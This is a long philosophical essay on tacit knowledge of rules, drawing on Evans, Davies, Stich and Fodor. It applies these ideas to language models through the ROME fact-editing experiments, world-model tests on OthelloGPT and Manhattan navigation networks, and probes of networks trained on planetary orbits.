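A causal common factor is not a step in a procedure. In his work on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished a description of what a system computes (level 1) from a description of the algorithm it uses (level 2). Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, added a level 1.5 between them, which specifies the information the algorithm draws on without specifying the algorithm itself.

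All competent speakers of Evans's language are alike at level 1, since they give the same meanings to the same sentences. A speaker who draws on 100 separate pieces of information differs at level 1.5 from one who draws on separate information about names, predicates and how to join them. Two speakers of the second kind are alike at level 1.5, but they differ at level 2 if they use different algorithms, such as one that starts with the name and one that starts with the predicate.

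Chomsky's claim that an internalised grammar does not describe the steps of producing a sentence makes sense if the grammar is a description at level 1.5. Evidence about which abilities a speaker gains or loses together would then bear directly on the grammar, and evidence about the order or timing of the speaker's steps only indirectly.

### Whether the state has the content of the axiom

Wright accepts that the data Evans wanted would be highly significant, but asks why they should lead anyone to T2. One could keep T1, with its list of 100 meanings, and add that a single brain state plays a part in understanding every sentence that contains "a". This addition is about causes and doesn't mention John. If it accounts for the data, the data don't show that the speaker has a state with the content that "a" refers to John.

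According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, the philosopher Alexander Miller replied that if a theory must yield the meanings of sentences to be satisfactory, it is a theory of meaning whatever its axioms state. This defends calling it a theory of meaning more than it defends the content of the state. A better reply seems to come from considering how a speaker revises what she understands. Suppose she learns that "Fa" is now about Peter. Wright's addition implies that a state behind the other nine sentences may have changed, but not what those sentences will now mean to her. To predict that, one has to add that the state contributes John, or now Peter, to the meaning of each sentence, which is very nearly what the axiom states.

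Wright also objects that Evans's definitions are circular. They explain knowing a name in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate in terms of knowing names. Wright admits that ordinary understanding is like this, since understanding a name is partly being able to understand sentences whose other words one already understands. But he thinks an account of a disposition should specify what it is a disposition to do and in what circumstances, and Evans's definitions include each disposition in the circumstances for the other. Davies's version is less exposed to this objection because it starts from what speakers do with whole sentences and looks for causes that those performances share.

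Wright's own proposal begins with homing pigeons. To understand how pigeons find their way home from unfamiliar places, one could write a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense and outputs a direction to fly, and then investigate how pigeons embody that program. Nobody would say that a pigeon knows the program. A theory of meaning could be a program in this sense, which philosophers could write without doing experiments and scientists could then look for in speakers. Wright sees no general reason why each axiom should have its own state, and he says that the idea of embodying information urgently needs clarification. But it is hard to see how to clarify it without something like Davies's condition, because many programs would send a pigeon in the same directions, and something has to make it true that the pigeon embodies one of them and not the others.

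Heal has the opposite worry, that Davies's account makes tacit knowledge too easy to have. In her example, someone has a spare heart inside her. When she wonders how another person's heart will respond to three flights of stairs, an unconscious mechanism feeds the spare heart suitable inputs and records its output, and the answer "120 per minute" comes to mind. The spare heart's size, layout and muscle resilience each affect a whole class of her answers. Changing one of these features would change only that class, just as changing one axiom in a theory of hearts would. By Davies's condition, she has tacit knowledge of such a theory merely because she has a heart she can consult.

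Heal notes that the case is unusual because the theory is bound to be true if the spare heart resembles other people's, and because it makes no sense to suppose that she could forget part of it. Heal thinks these features make this knowledge look superior to the ordinary kind, so they are no reason to withhold the term. Requiring a theory to have a sentence-like form would avoid the result, but it would also exclude much that Davies wants to include. It seems better to accept that a working model of something counts as tacit knowledge of how that thing works, and that "theory" here means much less than it usually does.

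### States that are not beliefs

Evans denied that tacit knowledge is knowledge or belief in the ordinary sense. As Wright presents the argument, Evans compares a person with a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, hide it from her family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little each day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it was once ill and now avoids the food.

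A speaker's state for "a" resembles the rat's. It helps her to understand and produce sentences containing "a" and has no other use. Evans, quoted in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, calls such a state "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs". The speaker need not have the concepts a theorist uses to describe the state.

Stephen Stich made a similar distinction three years before Evans. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich 1978) calls a psychological state subdoxastic if it helps cause beliefs but isn't itself a belief. Stich's first example is grammar. People who have never studied grammar can learn from a few examples to sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, and their judgments are impressively consistent. They form a belief about each sentence but can't say how they arrived at it. Stich thinks it plausible that they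 have states that store information about the grammar, and if so, those states are subdoxastic.

He finds the same thing in vision. In Béla Julesz's experiments, each eye saw a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The viewers believed that some dots looked nearer, but had no idea that their visual system had been comparing the two images.

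Stich thinks the states behind grammar lack two features of beliefs. People can normally report what they believe and become conscious of it, and their beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to yield almost any further belief. For example, a linguist may tacitly know a rule R and also believe, as part of her work, that if R holds then so does some claim P about the language. If her knowledge of R were a belief, she could infer P, but she may spend years denying both R and P.

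The second feature also deals with a case that the first does not settle. In experiments by the psychologist E. H. Hess, men rated a photograph of a woman as more attractive when he had retouched it to enlarge her pupils, and they could not explain why. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked. Stich is inclined to say that the question would have given them a new belief rather than brought to mind one they already had, because the original state was isolated from the rest of their beliefs.

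Thomas Nagel disputed the view that speakers have no access to the rules of their language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1969 that people often feel a sense of recognition when they are shown a well-formulated rule of grammar. He compared this to a patient in psychoanalysis who comes to acknowledge a feeling as her own, and took it as a reason to say that speakers know the rules. This is plausible for a rule such as putting adjectives of size before adjectives of colour. Stich replied that most of the rules linguists propose are too abstract and technical for people to recognize in this way.

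Whether these internal states count as knowledge depends on what knowledge requires. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* grants that Evans and Davies found ways to tell equivalent theories apart, but concludes that what they describe "isn't any form of knowledge" because it has no connection with reasons or justification. Evans and Stich could accept most of this and still hold that the states exist and explain performance. Budding keeps the term "knowledge" because it is established, but relies only on the states' explanatory role.

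Michael Devitt's position is close to this. He holds that a speaker can embody rules without knowing them, because they can be built into the way she processes language without her representing them. A pocket calculator's circuits embody rules for adding, but nobody supposes that it knows arithmetic. Devitt can therefore agree that a speaker has causal common factors and still deny that she has knowledge. He also doubts that the rules she embodies are the ones linguists write down. This is a substantive disagreement, and Davies's condition gives a way to test it. Slezak (2007), in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, thinks Devitt's criticism of Chomsky rests on a misunderstanding of the special status of computational formalisms in Chomsky's work. If Slezak is right, much of the argument over whether speakers know their grammar is about a claim that Chomsky's theory does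 not need.

### One structure behind many rules

The philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's criterion misclassifies systems. In a neural network that spreads its information over all its weights, almost every part contributes to almost every case, so there may be no component that serves exactly the cases covered by one rule. A look-up table has no such component either, so the criterion groups the two together, although they work very differently.

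Schröder proposed a modified understanding of causal systematicity to distinguish them. He connected it with the idea that one structure can be the basis of several dispositions. Copper, for example, conducts both electricity and heat well because of its free electrons. A single set of weights might similarly be the basis of many dispositions, one for each rule, without containing a separate part for any of them. Schröder also distinguished whether a rule is psychologically real from whether it causes anything by itself, and held that an implicit rule might be real without being a cause.

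The amendment would let in systems that Davies's criterion excludes, but it weakens the reply to Quine. That reply depended on a system being able to lose or revise one rule while keeping the others unchanged. If every rule rests on the same structure, damage to that structure might affect all of them at once, and patterns of loss would no longer show which rules the system has. Retraining a network on one case could still change its answers in the other cases under the same rule and leave the rest alone. That would distinguish the network from a look-up table, even if nobody could locate the rule in the network.

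## Whether a neural network can have such a state

Davies developed his account of tacit knowledge partly to say what it would take for a neural network to know rules, and he concluded that networks don't qualify. Others have denied on more general grounds that networks can know rules, either because a network contains no written rules or because only a person can follow a rule. Budding argues that recent language models do qualify, and her main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers rewrote single facts inside a model.

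### Rules that are wired in

In the 1980s many psychologists adopted neural networks as models of the mind, an approach called "connectionism". Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They held that such networks can't encode explicit rules, because they lack both the symbols for writing a rule down and a mechanism for applying it. If they are right, and knowing a rule requires storing it explicitly, then these networks don't know any rules.

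But Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't think that a system has to store its rules. Even an ordinary computer can't read all its instructions from a list, because something has to carry out the instruction to read. They compare this to Lewis Carroll's regress, the one Ryle borrowed. Engineers can build a whole program into the circuits, as long as the program never has to examine or change itself. Alan Turing's universal machine simulates other machines by reading descriptions of them, but the machines it simulates may run without containing any description of themselves. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a conventional computer does have to write down the data it works on. An Othello program would need a record of the board, but its rule about flanking could be built into the circuits.

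Budding adds that "explicit" can mean two things. Suppose a network learns that verbs agree with their subjects, and researchers need special tools to find the rule in its weights. The rule is tacit in the sense that nobody can simply read it off, but it is also explicit in a sense if researchers can find it and describe it. A rule would be tacit in a stronger sense if the structure behind it guided the network's behaviour but nobody could say what that structure meant, even in principle.

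Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection is that the representations in the networks they describe lack internal structure. A conventional machine can have a single operation that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into "P", however long P and Q are. In these networks, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and a connection lets the first activate the second. The first node doesn't contain the second, so inferring "C" from "C and D" takes another pair of nodes and another connection. Such a network could easily make one inference and not the other. People don't have gaps like that, so Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a network of this kind. In Davies's terms, they are describing a look-up table, with no causal common factor for inferences of the same form.

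This is a good objection to a network with a separate node for each thought, but not to networks in general. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already tried many times to give networks structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accept that a network could implement a conventional machine. So one has to examine a network to find out whether it is a list.

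### Rules and the people who follow them

Some philosophers deny that anything inside a brain or a neural network is a rule. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two interpreters of Wittgenstein, argued in *Language, Sense and Nonsense* (1984) that rules are standards that people use to teach, to correct mistakes and to justify what they do. If someone objects to a bishop's move, for example, the player can cite the rule that bishops move diagonally. Nobody can cite a rule hidden in the brain or in a network's weights, so on this view nobody is following it.

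John Searle reached a similar conclusion because he held that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. When a person turns her head, a reflex turns her eyes the opposite way and keeps her view steady. Searle thought there was only a reflex here, which works as if she were unconsciously following a rule about moving her eyes. He took the same view of rules of grammar that no speaker could ever bring to mind.

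Goddu, Noë and Thompson make a related objection in *LLMs don't know anything*. They argue that crediting language models with "instrumental knowledge" because their outputs are appropriate, as some have proposed, treats them as agents rather than as models. A meteorologist's model predicts rain, but nobody thinks it knows that rain is coming.

The usual reply distinguishes what a person knows from the states of a subsystem inside her. In Julesz's dot experiments, for example, the viewer's visual system compared the two images, but the viewer did not. Baker and Hacker hold that such states don't justify anything, and Searle holds that they never become conscious. Even if they are right, their arguments don't establish whether a speaker understands a hundred sentences by means of twenty states or a hundred, which is a question about causes.

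This reply fits a network less well than a person. A speaker's insulated states belong to someone who also has beliefs and can give reasons, while OthelloGPT seems to be a subsystem with no person around it. It could still have tacit knowledge in the internal-state sense, but it would be odd to say that somebody knows the rules. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the stronger claim that our ordinary practice of ascribing mental states gives us some reason to ascribe them to language models, provided we can understand the states in undemanding terms. It counts knowledge and belief among these, and recommends more caution about consciousness. Searle would not accept this, since he thought every mental state had to be at least potentially conscious.

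### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

Davies's own objection, which doesn't depend on persons or on written rules, concerns his condition that the inputs covered by a rule share a property that activates the common factor. He calls this property syntactic, but he means only that it is a physical property of the input that determines what the input causes.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave a reason to doubt that networks have such properties. In the networks he had in mind, the numbers stand for features much finer than everyday concepts. One might try to find a network's pattern for coffee by subtracting its pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup with coffee in it. The remainder would include features such as hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would leave features of dry granules instead. Neither remainder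 is the pattern for coffee in general. Budding gives a verbal version, in which "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" contain the same word but produce different patterns in the network.

Davies concluded that different inputs about coffee may set off different processes, so they need not share a single mechanism. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes Smolensky's position as "Newtonian", meaning that a set of rules describes an idealised part of what a network does, but the network's behaviour doesn't come from knowing those rules, even tacitly. The alternative is a "rogue" model, in which one of two systems, or one aspect of a single system, actually embodies the rules.

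Davies's argument has two problems. First, patterns that differ overall can still have something in common. Some weighted sum of the numbers might be high whenever coffee is involved, and a later part of the network might respond to that sum. A high sum would then be a shared physical property that engages a single mechanism, which is all Davies requires. Second, Schröder (1998) argued in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to imply that the inputs are in a language of thought. This makes it easier for a network to qualify, because it doesn't need the sentence-like structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

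The other problem is that a language model begins with the kind of property Davies thought was missing. GPT-style models first replace each token with a fixed series of numbers, and some of them add numbers for its position. "Coffee" therefore starts with the same numbers in every sentence, apart from any adjustment for position, and context changes them only in later layers. Davies's objection is stronger for inputs that are similar in meaning but share no words, such as "Paris" and "the French capital".

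### Nearness in place of a shared property

Budding keeps Davies's requirement of a causal common factor and his condition that inputs and outputs represent something. Words meet this second condition. She relaxes his condition about syntactic properties, so the model only has to map inputs with similar meanings to nearby points, rather than give them an identical syntactic property.

Embeddings, the series of numbers that a model uses for words, do this mapping. Each embedding can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Budding thinks this leads the model to process similar inputs in similar ways, but she admits it is hard to confirm that they take identical paths.

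Nearness doesn't guarantee a common cause, since a table that looks up exact coordinates could give two neighbouring points unrelated answers. Many rules also don't group cases by nearness in meaning. "The dogs bark" and "the taxes rise" mean very different things, but agreement requires a plural verb in both, while "the dog barks" is close in meaning to "the dogs bark" and needs a singular verb. Similarly, two Othello boards that differ by one disc can have different legal moves.

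Budding could reply that plural subjects lie close together along one dimension, even if they are far apart in others. But then they share a property, their position along that dimension, and Budding had no need to relax Davies's condition. Either way, her case depends on evidence that a model has causal common factors, which she takes from an experiment on stored facts.

### Rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied two early language models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". To find out which activations matter for this prediction, they ran the model three times. In the first run, they recorded the normal activations. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made "Seattle"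 much less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one layer and one token, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of this effect seemed to pass through the feed-forward modules, which process each token separately.

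Meng and colleagues then treated one of these modules as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the pattern of activity inside the module at the end of the subject's name, and a matrix of weights W turns it into the value Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they computed a key k* for "Space Needle" and searched for a value v* that would produce the answer "Paris". The key varied with the words before the name, a form of Smolensky's problem, so they averaged it over a set of short random openings. They then changed W so that it would turn k* into v*, with as little effect as possible on other keys. They called the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

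The formula for the edit shows how nearness comes in. For any key k, the edit changes the module's output by s(k)(v* − Wk*), where

s(k) = (C⁻¹k* · k) / (C⁻¹k* · k*)

and C is a matrix that summarises how keys vary in ordinary text. The number s(k) measures how well k matches k*. It is 1 for k* itself, so that key gets the full change. A key with a score of 0.5 gets half of it, and a key with a score of 0 gets none. The edit therefore has a graded effect on nearby keys, without a sharp boundary between the inputs it covers and those it doesn't.

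"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its editing method, ROME, by inserting thousands of false facts one at a time, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. A paraphrase counted as a success if the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paper also tested neighbouring facts for which the old answer was still right. For example, an edit that moves Paris out of France should leave Marseille there. It compared ROME with fine-tuning, in this case further training of a single layer on the new sentence.

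| Model and method | Paraphrases that favour the new answer | Neighbouring facts that keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.1% | 78.9% |

An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which is a generous standard. On the exact sentence used for the edit, GPT-J gave the new answer a probability that was on average 99.4 percentage points higher than the old one's. On paraphrases, the difference was 74.1 points.

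Budding thinks this is roughly the pattern to expect if the edit changed a causal common factor. She attributes the imperfections to edits that missed a common factor, or to factors that overlap in the network.

### What a successful edit shows

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. On average, edits at layer 6, the usual choice, achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. Edits at every other layer they tried except the last achieved over 96%. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact and layer raised this only to 94.8%. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer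 can override information the model has gathered at others.

Budding takes this to mean that tracing may not reliably locate causal common factors, and suggests that a factor may be spread over several layers. But the result raises a bigger problem for her argument, because if an edit can override a fact from a place where the model did not store it, the edit's success doesn't tell us how the model produced its answers before the edit.

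Suppose a surgeon fitted List, the reader who memorised 125 pronunciations, with a device that changed the first sound of every string beginning with "b". All 25 of those pronunciations would change together and the other 100 would stay the same, just as if List had a rule for an initial "b". But List had no such rule before the operation. ROME may work like this device. Meng and colleagues chose the new value partly to work after many different openings, so some of the generalisation came from how they built the edit. The change to W also has such a simple form that researchers can use it to identify the edited layer, according to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025). Researchers can also use ROME without knowing where the model's original answer came from. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applied it to moral judgments about actions in GPT-2 XL at a default layer, without any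 tracing.

Ordinary retraining is closer to what Davies meant by revision, because nobody designs the change to spread. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning on the new sentence changed the model's answers to most paraphrases, but also made it get many neighbouring facts wrong. When Meng and colleagues limited how much the weights could change, the model kept the old answer for 70.3% of neighbouring facts but favoured the new answer for only 48.7% of paraphrases. A speaker who learns that "a" now names Peter revises exactly the sentences that contain "a", and neither result matches that pattern. But fine-tuning is a crude way to teach a single fact, so this is only weak evidence against a common factor.

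The tracing results do concern the unedited model, and they suggest that the state at the end of a name carries much of the information the model uses. But each trace concerns one sentence, and a common factor has to work across many. It would be more informative to copy the state from one wording of a fact into a run on another wording and see whether the answer carried over. Budding's 2025 doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, sets out stricter criteria for interventions, based on James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. She applies them to two methods but finds only what she calls preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge.

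The editing results count against Davies's doubt about context. As Hase and colleagues explain, the test paraphrases always kept the subject's exact name but put unrelated text in front of it. The edits therefore show that a name can engage the same mechanism in different contexts, but not that inputs with similar meanings and different names would engage it too, which Budding's relaxed condition was meant to cover.

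### Whether a fact is a rule

Budding counts facts as "semantic rules". The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris resembles a rule in that it covers many questions in many wordings. But in Evans's language, the state for "a" helps a speaker understand ten sentences with different meanings, because it combines with a different predicate each time. A state for the Eiffel Tower's location mostly leads to the same answer. It is more like one of List's 125 items would be if List could recognise the string in any handwriting. A look-up table with a separate entry for every fact could get perfect scores on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, if each entry tolerated rewording.

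Some of the edited models' outputs do more than reword the new fact. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Budding reports that when researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The new facts seem to have combined with other things the models had learned.

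But the edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit. A person who learned that the first sentence was false would normally give up the second too. Meng and colleagues also didn't investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which is closer to what a game or a grammar requires. Othello's flanking rule allows different moves on different boards, so a state for that rule would have to help produce many different answers.

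## What behaviour can show beyond legal next moves

The usual measure of whether a network's play follows the rules is how often its top-ranked move is legal, but a model with no information about the board can get a nearly perfect score.

### A player that ignores the board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for a variant of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each of which holds n discs. They play until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. The model does not use any information about previous moves and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. When n is 1,000, its predictions are legal on more than 99% of boards.

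Checking one move at a time misses the problem because most boards allow the same moves. For example, if each column holds 1,000 discs, an empty board and a board with 500 discs in the first column both allow a move in any of the seven columns. Their legal moves differ only after 500 more discs go into the first column of each board, which fills that column on the second board but not on the first.

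Correcting the score for lucky guesses doesn't solve this. *MetaOthello* uses the score

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P is the correct spread of probability over the next moves, Q is the model's, U is an even spread over all moves, and D measures how far one spread is from another. A perfect predictor gets 1 and a pure guesser gets 0. But when every column is open, the even spread is also the correct one, so both distances are zero and the score is undefined.

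### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues look beyond the next move. They treat a game as a finite set of states, with rules for how each move leads from one state to another. In Othello, a state is the board position and whose turn it is. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that, in the smallest such description, any two different states can be told apart by some sequence of moves that is legal from one but not from the other. This suggests two tests.

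The compression test takes two sequences of moves, s₁ and s₂, that reach the same state. The rules allow the same continuations after both, so the model should too. Networks rarely give any move a probability of exactly zero, so a continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every move in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations that the model allows after s₁, and the model fails on the pair if it doesn't allow all of them after s₂.

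The distinction test takes two sequences that reach different states. Let L(s) be the continuations that the rules allow after s, and M(s) those that the model allows. Let B be the shortest continuations that separate the two states, meaning that they are legal after s₁ but become illegal after s₂ at their last move. Let B′ be the shortest continuations that separate s₁ from s₂ according to the model. Then

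recall = the share of B that lies in M(s₁) but not in M(s₂)

precision = the share of B′ that lies in L(s₁) but not in L(s₂)

Recall is low when the model misses real differences, and precision is low when it treats the wrong continuations as differences. The Connect-4 guesser passes the compression test perfectly because it allows every move after every sequence, but its recall is zero.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

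Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained to give directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as north or east. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from routes that were shortest under one of 50 invented traffic patterns, and a third from random wandering.

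| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks do very well on the usual measures, and the first also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of endpoints. But it handled detours badly. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The network that learned from random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns, and 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters. That last figure fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal turn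 the network had ranked lowest.

They also tried to draw the map that best fitted each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they took correct routes and added random errors at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. This rules out randomly scattered errors as the explanation, but the network might still have a good map and track its position less reliably in some places than in others.

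The compression scores are hard to interpret. An ideal predictor of the routes with traffic would not get a perfect score, because the turns a driver has already taken are evidence about the traffic, so two drivers at the same corner with the same destination could have different likely routes ahead. The random routes don't have this problem, so their score of 0.50 is more informative, but it depends heavily on the threshold ε. At ε = 0.0001, the same network scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall, which is a fairly good result. At ε = 0.000001, compression rose to 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the network then allowed almost everything.

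The test is also very strict. Suppose a network's outputs after two routes to the same corner had a one-in-a-thousand chance of differing at each turn, independently of the other turns. If each of the 30 continuations had 50 turns, there would be 1,500 chances for a difference, and the network would pass only about 22% of the time.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) kept pairs of routes fixed and moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but in 99.8% of conditions the right intersection could still be decoded from the network after both routes. Illegal moves became more common over the same distances, and their rate had a correlation of −0.957 with the compression score. The network seems to have represented the two routes as meeting, and then to have stopped tracking its position accurately further on. A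 low compression score therefore doesn't establish that a network treats one place as two.

### Championship games and random games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of OthelloGPT, one trained on human championship games and the other on random legal games. In the detour test, they replaced some of the network's moves with other legal moves and counted the games in which every move the network produced was legal.

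| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |

When it chooses every move itself, the championship network plays whole games legally, presumably because its choices keep it in familiar games. It fails as soon as someone else chooses a few moves. The other network behaves almost exactly as a player with a correct record of the board would. So two networks can look the same in ordinary play and have very different dispositions. Quine asked which dispositions could favour one hypothesis about a speaker over another, and a detour test reveals some dispositions that ordinary play does not.

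It is unclear whether random games teach the rules better than good games do. Champions avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so their games give a network little evidence for telling the two apart. But the championship collection was also much smaller, and results from chess favour good games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks on lists of chess moves and had them play Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A network trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95% of these contests, compared with 82% for one trained on the same number of high-quality games and 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. These results don't settle the question, because a network that plays well may simply win sooner and have fewer chances to make an illegal move.

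### What a network finds easy to learn next

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks generalise when they learn something new. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences leading to the same board had the same label. They then trained the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences and looked at the labels it gave to others, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. If the network processes sequences in terms of the boards they lead to, a label it learns for one sequence should carry over to every other sequence that reaches the same board.

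Two quantities measure this. Let φ(x) be the board that sequence x leads to, and let m(x) be the label that the network gives to x after the extra training. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

with the probabilities taken over sets of labels and pairs of sequences. A network that gave every sequence the same label would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The test resembles revision in Davies's sense, except that it looks for a state shared by sequences that reach one board, not for a state shared by cases of one rule.

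A transformer trained on Othello, the same kind of network as OthelloGPT, chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues take such scores as a sign that the network doesn't generalise based on the board. However, a transformer that had never seen Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello improved neither score. The training clearly taught the network something about the board, because when both transformers were then trained to tell which colour had more discs, the one with Othello training reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%. Across five kinds of network, those with better bias scores tended to do better at such tasks, but the scores can't directly measure how much a network has learned about the board.

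Vafa and colleagues broke down the transformer's low D-IB score by whether the two different boards in each pair had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the other pairs, so it was more likely to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same moves. The researchers also trained Mamba networks, which have a different architecture, to output the whole board. These often produced a board with some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

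This makes sense, because the training rewards only the prediction of moves. But a network needs to track more than the current set of legal moves, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones after the next move. The version of OthelloGPT trained on random games scored 1.00 on distinction recall, so it must track more than the current legal moves. The bias results are better evidence of which similarities a network relies on when it learns a new task than of everything it tracks.

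### Ellipses and forces

The same paper has an experiment about planets, which earlier served as an example of things that conform to Kepler's laws without knowing them. Here a network had to predict where the planets would go. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for). They then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Newton's law says that

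F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's force predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simpler method that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

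The comparison favours the simpler method, because that method had the masses. The network could not have worked out m₁ from the positions, since a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. In a separate test on planets in our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses mattered less, and the network still did badly.

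*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the failure came from how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from its tokens with an R² of just 0.86, and applying the law of gravity requires accurate distances.

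Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simplified orbits, using the coordinates themselves and adding noise to make the networks robust to their own errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With the last 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise.

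For a single planet, fitting an ellipse and calculating forces give the same path. The two methods are like Quine's two grammars, in that accurate orbit predictions are not evidence for one over the other. So a network that fails the force test may have learned a real law of planetary motion other than the one the researchers tested for. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from probes, so it does not show which method each network follows.

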